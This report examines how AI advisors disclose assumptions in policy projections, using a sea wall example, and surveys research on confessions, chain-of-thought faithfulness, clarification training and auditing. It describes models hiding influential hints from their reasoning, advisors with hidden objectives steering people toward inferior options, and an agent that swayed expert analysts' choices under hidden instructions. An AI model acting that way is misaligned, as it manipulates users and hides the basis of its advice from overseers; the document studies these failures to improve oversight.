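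The main objection is that a model that says it has no assumptions to report gives the judge no specific claim to check. The judge has to find any missing assumption without help, which is as hard as checking the original answer. Suppose the judge notices an unlisted discount rate in only 2% of cases, and mistakes a correct note about the rate for an error in 5%. A model then passes 98% of the time if it leaves the rate out and 95% of the time if it discloses it, so the training favours leaving it out.

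Developers can change these odds by giving the judge more computing power than the model it is judging, or by penalising omissions more heavily than mistaken disclosures. With the figures above, the penalty for an omission that the judge catches would have to be more than 2.5 times as large. Assumptions may also be easier to judge than faults, since the report only has to establish that there was a choice of discount rate, not which rate is right.

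Developers could also plant assumptions themselves, for example by putting a 4% rate in a script, and check whether the model's report mentions them. This helps only if the model then also reports assumptions that nobody planted, and there is some evidence for such transfer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes models that were trained to admit simple factual mistakes and also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in adversarial tests. It also proposes training a separate set of weights to write the honest reports and switching it off while the model writes its answer, so that this training cannot make the answers worse.

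Penalizing models heavily for omitting assumptions may lead them to report assumptions they did not use. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes tests in which the language model Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a memo listed a discount rate that had no effect on the answer, the ministry would waste time disputing that rate.

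Almost all of the failures that OpenAI describes occurred where the instructions were ambiguous or where the model had made a mistake without detecting it. A default assumption such as the 4% is similar, because nothing in the process may have marked it as a choice, and asking for an honest account would not change that. The small reproduction supports this reading. Asking the model to number every word before writing its report eliminated most of the mistaken confessions, so the model had mainly lacked a check, not a reason to be honest.

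Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a model may answer the questions on a form honestly but not disclose what nobody thought to ask about. A form for projections could at least include questions about the discount rate, the baseline and whose losses count, because economists already know that these often matter. But its designers could not anticipate something as specific as a conversion error in data from Uzbekistan.

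Models may not report gaps in their data even when given a form with a place to do so. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of data work in which a second, broader query had never returned its results. Each log ended with a question that only the broader query could answer. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, the model said yes for every log that had passed the initial checks. But when it had to answer the log's question and then fill in a form with a section for unresolved matters, it wrote on about 70% of the forms that there were none.

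In the second of two runs, Rocchia compared each form with the answer above it. The forms mentioned the missing data in all 30 cases where the answer did, and in none of the 70 where the answer ignored it. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt instead of a form worked better, cutting the share of answers that ignored the missing data from 73% to 9%. Most of the other answers still gave the outdated figure, but with a caveat.

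Rocchia tested prompts, not training, and the model wrote the form in the same pass as the answer, whereas OpenAI requests its reports afterwards. Even so, the result is a reason for ministries to be cautious about adding an "assumptions" box to their templates. Asking the advisor a direct question, such as which discount rate the calculation used, would probably reveal more than the box.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

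If a model's chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning) accurately reflected how it reached its answer, a reviewer could look for assumptions there and might not need a separate report of them.

To test whether a model states its assumptions, researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates at which these models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more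 on how developers had trained a model than on its size.

Young also describes a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is discouraging for getting models to disclose their assumptions, because a conventional discount rate is more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

The reader may not see what the model's reasoning contains anyway. A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

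| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Some of the search words were common ones, such as "source" and "consistent", so a long chain of thought will contain some of them by accident, and the true gap may be smaller. But none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words. A ministry that receives only the final memo could easily miss an assumption that its advisor had written in its chain of thought.

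Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the usual interpretation of hint tests. Any explanation in words must leave out much of what happens inside a model, so a missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. When the reasoning did not mention the hint, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed up to 60% of answers in some settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

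They also generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was that a professor favoured some answer, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations for one of their three models, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance.

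The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations mentions it is 89%. Someone who reads a single explanation would still see the hint only about one time in eight. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove an explanation false. But the distinction hardly matters to a minister who reads one memo, because an assumption the memo omits for brevity is still hidden.

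Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to make the reasoning do more of the work. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, one of their conditions for faithful reasoning is

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Once someone has read a model's written reasoning, the prompt should reveal almost nothing more about the answer. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates this condition. One way to train for it is to block the direct connection from the prompt to the answer whenever the model is updated, so that the model learns to pass information through the reasoning. This and related methods made the use of hints, and cheating on programming tests, more visible in the written reasoning.

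Reasoning can meet this condition and still omit the 4% discount rate, because the rate came from training and was never in the ministry's prompt. Jia and colleagues also require that the reasoning be enough to determine the answer, which would help more here. A reader with no rate in mind could not tell from "a $5 billion loss in 50 years" that the wall is not worthwhile. But Jia and colleagues test this requirement with a second language model, and if that model shares the 4% default, it will predict the answer even when the reasoning omits the rate.

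### Counterfactual simulation training

A good explanation should also tell the reader what the model would have done if things had been different. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a reward. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and make a second version without the cue.
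2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the first question with its reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to mention the cue, and try again up to ten times.
5. Train the model to write more reasoning of the kind that allowed a correct prediction, and less of the kind that did not.

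In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving for breakfast, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no, explaining that the offence was minor, and did not mention her opinion. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust to her view, and then answered no. The simulator could now predict that without her remark the model would have answered yes.

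The model still deferred to the user. The training rewards an accurate account of what influenced an answer, whether or not the influence was good. An advisor trained this way might keep using 4%, but it would say so, which is all that disclosure requires.

On a set of short logic problems, the simulator initially detected 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Training worked better than every prompt Hase and Potts tried, including one that described the test to the model. It also improved results for cues that were not used in training, but usually lowered accuracy on the questions by one or two percentage points.

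The gains were much smaller for changes other than removing a cue. When a language model invented the changed questions, for example by asking about the "least" instead of the "most", training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. Practice with one kind of change did not help with the other. Training also helped little with cues against an answer. On a 0-to-100 score that penalises both missed and invented influences, results for these cues rose only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer.

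*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that methods of this kind each optimise one proxy for faithfulness, and that the gains may not appear on other measures.

### Grading a list of assumptions

The same test could grade an advisor's list of assumptions, although no published experiment seems to do this for projections. The closest proposal, in *Position* (2026), is to change the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and train the model until its behaviour matches that reasoning. The discussion below extends this idea and the method of Hase and Potts to the sea wall.

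Suppose the advisor says that the $1 billion wall "is not worthwhile" and lists a discount rate of 4%. Hase and Potts could delete a cue from the prompt, but here the prompt never contained the 4%. Telling the advisor to use 2% would mainly test whether it follows instructions. A better way to test whether it used 4% is to vary the cost of the wall without specifying a rate. The wall's benefit is $1.86 billion at 2%, $0.70 billion at 4% and $0.17 billion at 7%, so an advisor using 4% should recommend the wall only if it costs less than $0.70 billion.

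| Cost of the wall in the new request | Advice if the rate is 2% | Advice if the rate is 4% | Advice if the rate is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Build | Don't build | Don't build |
| $0.5 billion | Build | Build | Don't build |
| $0.1 billion | Build | Build | Build |

A simulator given the list will predict the pattern of advice that fits a 4% rate. If the advisor still advises against a wall that costs $0.5 billion, the stated rate does not explain its advice, even if the rate looks sensible.

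Some correct predictions should earn the list nothing. Anyone who knows that the wall is not worth $1 billion can predict the first row without knowing the discount rate. Hase and Potts deal with this by comparing the simulator's predictions with those it makes from the answer alone, and the same subtraction works here:

credit = accuracy with the list − accuracy without the list

Most of the credit would come from the second row.

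To test for omissions, someone has to vary things that the list leaves out. Suppose the new request says that the wall costs $0.5 billion and the flood has a 50% probability. The expected benefit, discounted at 4%, falls to $0.35 billion, so an advisor that accounts for the probability should say no. If the list does not state that the original calculation treated the flood as certain, the simulator may assume that the $5 billion already accounted for the probability and wrongly predict yes. The list is penalized for this omission only if someone thinks to vary the probability, which is the same limit that Barak and colleagues describe for confessions. A language model could invent the changes, but Hase and Potts gained only two points in that setting.

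Scoring the advice rather than the exact benefit would favour stating material assumptions, meaning those that could change the advice. A small penalty for length would discourage listing the rest. The test would also have to change some assumptions together, because a pair such as the discount rate and the size of the loss may affect the advice only when both change.

If an advisor reverses its verdict by chance in one run out of five, even a perfect list of assumptions predicts only 80% of single runs, so the grader would need to repeat each request. A list that passes would predict how the advisor behaves across the requests tested, but it would not prove that the advisor used the stated rate in the original answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) suggests that such experiments can work without planted hints. It tests explanations of models' behaviour on natural requests and gives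 examples where the reasoning omitted important parts of a decision.

### Training models to ask

An advisor that asked the ministry for a discount rate would have one fewer assumption to disclose. But models often do not ask, even when a question is ambiguous. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a question about a company's tax losses, where the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

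They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do better, using two rewards in addition to the usual one for a correct answer. The first depends on how much the user's reply helps. It compares the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer with and without the reply:

gain = log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If it makes no difference, the gain is zero. The second reward is for deciding correctly whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one.

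On questions about financial tables, the untrained model never asked for clarification when it had to answer directly. When the prompt let it choose, it asked about clear questions more often (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%). Training improved this considerably, and the model then asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. But only 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Roughly three in five of its requests would be unnecessary, and busy officials might start to ignore them.

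In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) aimed to train a model to ask fewer and better questions. They removed details from descriptions of software faults, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask questions that were relevant to the repair and that a user could realistically answer. For example, a user could answer "What URL appears in the error message?" but not a question about the program's internal error handling. The trained model restored as much of the agent's performance as GPT-5 did, asking an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

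In both experiments, another language model played the user and had access to the missing information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used a similar set-up for image generation requests and found that the skill carried over to human users. But a person who wants a picture of a family at breakfast can usually say what is on the table, whereas a ministry may have no view on its discount rate, or its departments may disagree about it. In those cases, no reply will lead to a single correct answer that training can reward.

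The requirement that users be able to answer still suggests how an advisor should phrase its questions. Few officials could supply a pure rate of time preference, but more could find out whether the treasury's rules allow a discount rate below 3.3%. That is all the advisor needs to know about the rate for the sea wall.

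## Whether stated assumptions help the people who use a projection

If an advisor's memo states its 4% discount rate, officials might learn what the verdict on the sea wall depends on. They might also be able to change the rate to 2% and get a new figure. Or the statement might only reassure them, because a memo that lists its assumptions looks careful.

An experiment can separate these effects if it varies both the assumed rate and whether the memo states it. Suppose 50% of officials accept the advice when the memo omits the rate, and 70% accept it when the memo states the rate. If acceptance rises just as much when the stated rate breaks the treasury's rules, the disclosure has only reassured the officials. If acceptance rises for permitted rates and falls for forbidden ones, they have used the information.

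Asking people whether a projection helped them would not settle whether stated assumptions are useful, because people can call advice helpful even when it steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. In financial scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, these two shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. They were called helpful by 86.8% and 78.9% of participants, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor.

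### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how AI agents influence experts. According to Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The trial tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action caused. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour.

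The client was an invented farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service, which about 40% of members had joined. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but did not say how to measure productivity.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

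Turner (2026), a data scientist, sets out the options in the commentary *AI advice and expert judgment*. The share of analysts who followed the agent on each decision comes from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
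| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not, or a direct comparison adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 4%. Yield per dollar then rises by only about 1.9% (1.06/1.04 ≈ 1.019), so the service passes the board's test if the measure is yield per hectare but fails if it is yield per dollar.

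Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure somewhat overstates the agent's influence, because some analysts would have picked the same option anyway. The trial's main measure corrects for this:

flip rate = P(A | agent favours A) − P(A | agent favours B)

Here A and B are the two options for a decision. The flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. Roughly speaking, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured. In half of those, the agent favoured the option they chose by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

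Analysts who already had an opinion often gave it up when the agent disagreed. In 38 cases, an analyst had expressed a preference before the agent argued for an option. The analysts switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two decisions, and the analyst told it to go ahead with its recommendation.

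The agent also favoured one side of the final recommendation. Analysts recommended extending the service 54% of the time if their agent favoured that, and 36% if it did not. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). But the agent's influence on the earlier choices carried over to the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

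Afterwards the analysts had to explain, without looking back at the conversation, why they had chosen each option over the other. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who didn't mention the agent may not have been hiding its role, since the question asked only for their reasons, not where the reasons came from. But a board reading those answers could not have known that a coin flip had influenced them.

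### Open discussion without independent judgement

The agent discussed the choices openly and gave reasons, so for the analysts these were not hidden assumptions in the sense used here. The disclosure informed them, since they later recalled most of their decisions accurately. They could also have overruled the agent and changed an assumption at any point, but they seldom did.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that analysts mostly heard the case for only one option, because the agent rarely explained why a competent specialist might prefer the other. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this with anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. Cornelißen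 also points out that a review that looks only for errors will find nothing, because neither option is wrong.

An analyst who sees two defensible options and a good argument for only one of them may reasonably accept that argument. But the agent would have made an equally good argument for the other option if the coin had landed differently, so the analyst's agreement gave the board almost no evidence about which option suited the cooperative.

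The trial had no comparison group whose agent made the choices without disclosing them. Such a group might have accepted the agent's choices even more often, so the trial does not show that disclosure is useless.

The study has other limits. It used one fictional case with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, which makes it harder to select a favourable analysis afterwards, but they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is a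 better reason for caution about the 82%, which was not among the registered effects and comes from at most 50 recommendations spread over 16 combinations of coin flips.

An ordinary agent has no instructions to argue for one side, but it still has defaults. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. That agent might influence every analyst who uses it just as much, and all in the same direction.

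Working without the agent could be worse. Eleven other analysts chose to do so, and reviewers who did not know which analysts had used the agent found serious errors of method or code in six of those 11 analyses, compared with three of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The gap in errors is too large to attribute to chance, but people who decline an AI agent may differ in skill or effort from those who accept one. Still, if the agent accounts for even part of the difference, a ministry that banned agents to protect its officials' judgement would get more serious errors in their work.

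*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) found a less favourable pattern among 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to complete less because they broke the task into parts and checked the output.

### What disclosure does in human advice

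Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the reader's trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and co-authors published five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust, one of them on the BBC News website. People read figures such as an unemployment rate, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. The experiments used figures about the present rather than projections, and readers can trust a number without using it well. Still, the result supports writing "$0.70 billion at 4%, $1.86 billion at 2%" rather than warning that the benefit is uncertain.

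Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. The guessers were paid more for accurate guesses, but some advisers were paid more when the guesses were high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses became less accurate.

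To take an invented example, suppose the jar holds $18. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $21, the guesser takes off $2, and the guess of $19 is $1 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $27. The guesser is more sceptical and takes off $5, but the guess of $22 is less accurate, at $4 too high.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found in experiments that disclosure could also make people feel pressed to follow advice they trusted less, because refusing it would look like an accusation. That pressure eased when they could decide in private. It may matter less for AI advisors, since an official who overrules an AI system offends nobody. An AI advisor that states its discount rate also has no obvious reason to exaggerate to compensate. But readers probably still have difficulty working out how large a correction to make.

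Discount rates illustrate that difficulty. Replacing 4% with 2% multiplies the value of a benefit by about 1.2 if it arrives in ten years and by 2.6 if it arrives in 50. Few ministers could estimate either factor in their heads. A minister who reads "we used 4%" and thinks it rather high will probably adjust the benefit upwards, but may not realise that a lower rate would make the wall worth building.

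People may also be unaware that they need to correct anything. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students houses with manipulated listing prices. The price influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. Most students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features or their professional judgement. The analysts similarly explained their choices without mentioning the agent.

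Explanations from an AI system do not reliably help either. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a systematically biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the system had used did little to restore it. A clinician who sees this still has to infer what is wrong with the prediction. A plainly stated assumption should be easier to use, though the study did not test one.

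### Asking first, arguing both sides and changing the number

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial did not assign anyone to this, but the 38 cases in which analysts had spoken first give some idea of what to expect. When the agent disagreed, 40% of those analysts kept their own option. This is modest resistance, and people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who give one because a program asked. A written record of the first view might also help by showing later readers that the analyst had switched options.

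The other suggestion is that the agent give the best case for each option. This directly targets the one-sided advice in the trial, and it should be easy to do, since the same agent argued competently for whichever side the coin flip assigned. It has also not been tested in that setting. An agent could still argue better for its own default, and users would have more to read. A projection with seven key assumptions and two options for each would come with 14 arguments, so it would make sense to use the method only for material assumptions.

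Researchers have tested a more basic remedy, showing users the decisions an agent made without being asked. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies, one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto and the other from the University of Washington. In both, users deferred less to the agent and considered more alternatives, but needed extra review time or mental effort. Neither study involved real stakes or compared the method with asking clarifying questions first.

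The effort is a serious obstacle. In interviews for the DeepMind study, ten of 12 users said they watched their agents to catch errors, but 11 of the 12 turned to other work. A company that chose between designs by speed or ease of use would probably drop the display that made people think.

A tool that let users change an assumption and see the new result would do the arithmetic that readers cannot do in their heads. An official could set the discount rate to 2% and immediately see the wall's new benefit. Similarly, before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusions. There seems to be no published trial of whether letting users change assumptions improves decisions based on an AI advisor's projection.

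Related work gives a reason to test whether stated assumptions help people before relying on them. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores, with the option of using a statistical model's forecasts. People were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Evidently, they partly liked feeling in control. They were adjusting the model's output, whereas an official who changes a discount rate can learn what the output depends on. But a setting for the discount rate could give a ministry the same feeling of control while the calculation still treated the flood as certain and offered no way to change that assumption.

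## How an oversight body could audit a projection

A setting for the discount rate helps an official only with that assumption. Someone has to look for assumptions the advisor never mentioned to discover that the sea wall calculation treats the flood as certain. Busy officials rarely do this, and experts who work alongside an agent tend to adopt its choices. An oversight body, such as a national audit office, a fiscal council or a bank regulator, could check for them afterwards, with more time and less stake in the answer.

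### Seven rules for auditing a model

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result moves when its inputs vary. But the analyst decides which inputs to vary and how far, so anyone who disputes those decisions can dismiss the whole exercise. Andrea Saltelli, Silvio Funtowicz and others therefore extended the method to a model's purpose, framing and unstated premises, and called it sensitivity auditing. Lo Piano and colleagues explain its seven rules:

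1. Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics. Large models carry authority and discourage criticism, so the auditor compares a model's size with its purpose and the evidence behind it.
2. Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude. The auditor looks for premises that the modellers never wrote down or have since forgotten.
3. Detect garbage in, garbage out. Modellers may understate uncertainty to get a crisp result, and opponents of a regulation may overstate it.
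4. Find sensitive assumptions before they find you. Modellers should run these tests before a public dispute, whereas Nicholas Stern ran them only after critics had contested his climate estimates.
5. Aim for transparency. Outsiders should be able to obtain the model and understand it.
6. Do the right sums, not just the sums right. The auditor identifies who would gain and who would lose, and checks that the model covers what the losers care about.
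7. Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, which means varying the uncertain inputs together.

In 2017, Saltelli and Samuele Lo Piano applied the rules to a study of how the world could feed itself in 2050. The study projected that better farming techniques and healthier diets would reduce cultivated land by 438 million hectares. Estimates of the land under cultivation today are uncertain by around 20%, so a projection for 2050 with three significant digits is implausibly precise. When Saltelli and Lo Piano looked for hidden assumptions, they found that the study assumed crop yields would rise at a constant rate for decades, despite erosion and exhausted topsoil. The study also left out the cost of the change and the possibility that people would reject the new policies. All of these omissions made the result look better. Under the sixth rule, they objected that the study treated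 food security as a technical problem and ignored poorer countries' weak position in the food trade.

Most of these findings came from reading the study with some knowledge of soil and trade. Varying the model's inputs would not have revealed the missing trade problem. The audit shows that the 438 million figure is poorly supported, but it does not establish a better one.

### Grading where a number came from

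A related scheme, NUSAP, grades individual numbers. Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced it in 1990, and its name comes from the five entries in the table. The sea wall entries are invented.

| Entry | Meaning | The flood loss in the sea wall request |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number itself | 5 |
| Unit | What it measures | Billions of dollars of damage, in today's prices |
| Spread | The error in the number | 3 to 5 |
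| Assessment | A summary judgement of its quality | Pessimistic, since it is the top of the range |
| Pedigree | The quality of the process behind it | One consultant's estimate, never compared with a real flood |

Pedigree, the record of where a number came from, is the most useful entry for an AI advisor. A 4% discount rate from the treasury's manual and a 4% rate that a language model produced because it was a likely phrase have the same numeral, unit and spread, and differ only in pedigree. The accurate pedigree entry for the second rate may be "unknown".

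Checklists like these can easily become a formality. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2022), which oversees official statistics in Britain, includes tick-box statements in its guidance on models, including machine learning models, that inform policy. Tick boxes remind people of steps they might forget, but a ministry could honestly tick a box for documented assumptions even if its list left out the chance of a flood. AI makes checklists easier to fill in without thought, because a language model can write a paragraph under each of the seven rules in seconds. In Rocchia's experiment, such forms left out whatever the answer above them had left out.

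Lo Piano and colleagues accept that NUSAP's scores matter less than the reflection they prompt. But someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether any reflection took place. Requiring findings that another person can check would be better. Under the second rule, for example, the auditor might have to name an assumption missing from the advisor's list and give the result under an alternative, or describe the search that found no missing assumption. Involving the people the decision affects, as the method's designers intended, would also help. A fishing family is more likely than an auditor filling in a form to notice that the ministry valued the harbour at its market price.

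### The document, the record and the system

An audit of an AI advisor can examine the document the advisor delivered, the record of how it produced that document, and the system itself. No published standard seems to combine the three for projections, so what follows is a proposal.

An auditor can test the memo without cooperation from anyone involved in producing it, by giving it to an economist who has seen nothing else and asking them to reproduce its main figure. If the memo states a $5 billion loss 50 years from now and a 4% discount rate, the economist can quickly calculate the present value of $0.70 billion. If they can't reproduce the figure, the memo has left something out. A memo can pass this test and still hide an assumption, because a calculation that ignores the port's foreign owners can be reproduced exactly. The auditor should therefore also check whether the memo identifies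 the baseline, whose losses count, and who might react to the policy.

The record should contain the prompts, including any standing instructions from the AI provider, the model's version and settings, the sources it retrieved, and every version of the code with its results. With these, an auditor can check three things:

- whether the memo describes the final version of the script;
- how many analyses the agent ran before choosing one to report;
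- whether the prompt revealed which answer the official wanted.

The number of analyses matters because even a sound model can be chosen for giving the most favourable result out of a hundred. But the record contains only what somebody put in it, which is also a limit of open code in climate economics.

To learn what else the advisor might have done, the auditor has to run the system again, many times:

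1. Repeat the original request unchanged, to see how much the answer varies by chance.
2. Reword the request without changing its meaning, and remove any hint about the desired result.
3. Give the same requests to other companies' models.
4. Fix the assumptions at different defensible values, alone and in combination, and record the results.

The first three steps show which assumptions AI systems choose when nobody specifies them. The last step shows how much those choices affect the projection, and an auditor with the script can do that step without the AI system.

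The number of reruns an auditor needs depends on how rare a choice they want to catch. If a choice appears in one run out of 20, the auditor needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reruns show how the system usually behaves, so they can't confirm what it did in the original run. If 57 out of 59 reruns use a 4% rate, the original memo probably used it too, but the auditor would need the record of the original run to confirm it.

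### How much of the spread each assumption explains

The reruns with fixed assumptions produce a spread of results. An assumption's share of that spread is

S = Var(E[Y|a])/Var(Y)

Y is the projected result and a is the assumption. E[Y|a] is the average result when a is fixed at one value and everything else varies. Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. S is close to 1 if changing the assumption moves the average result a lot, and close to 0 if the average hardly moves.

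The four sea wall cases worked out earlier combine a discount rate of 2% or 3% with a loss of $5 billion or $3 billion. If they are equally likely, the variance of the benefit is 0.177. The average benefit is $1.49 billion at 2% and $0.91 billion at 3%, and the variance of those two averages is 0.082, so the discount rate explains 46% of the variance. By the same calculation, the size of the loss explains 51%, and the remaining 3% comes from the two acting together.

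An oversight body could use these shares to score how much a report discloses. The figures in this table are an illustration, not results from a real projection.

| Assumption | Share of the spread | Stated in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 70% | No |
| Climate damage | 20% | Yes |
| Economic growth | 10% | Yes |

The report states two of its three assumptions, but those two account for only 30% of the spread. The split can be even more uneven in practice. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the disagreement about it.

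Adding up shares works only if the assumptions don't interact. Suppose a flood either comes or doesn't, and a planned $10 billion port either exists by then or doesn't, with all four combinations equally likely. The wall saves $10 billion if there is both a flood and a port, and nothing otherwise. The flood explains one third of the variance, the port explains another third, and the last third comes from their interaction. A report that disclosed both assumptions would therefore score only 67% if the score added up just their separate shares.

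A second measure, the total share, includes an assumption's interactions:

T = 1 − Var(E[Y|all other assumptions])/Var(Y)

T is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone settled every other assumption. It is two thirds each for the flood and the port. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the two assumptions. If an auditor reports both S and T, readers can see how much of an assumption's influence depends on the others.

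The simple sum also fails if assumptions move together. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises the discount rate, so the discounting and growth assumptions in the table may not be independent. If two assumptions always rise and fall together, they explain the same variation in the projection.

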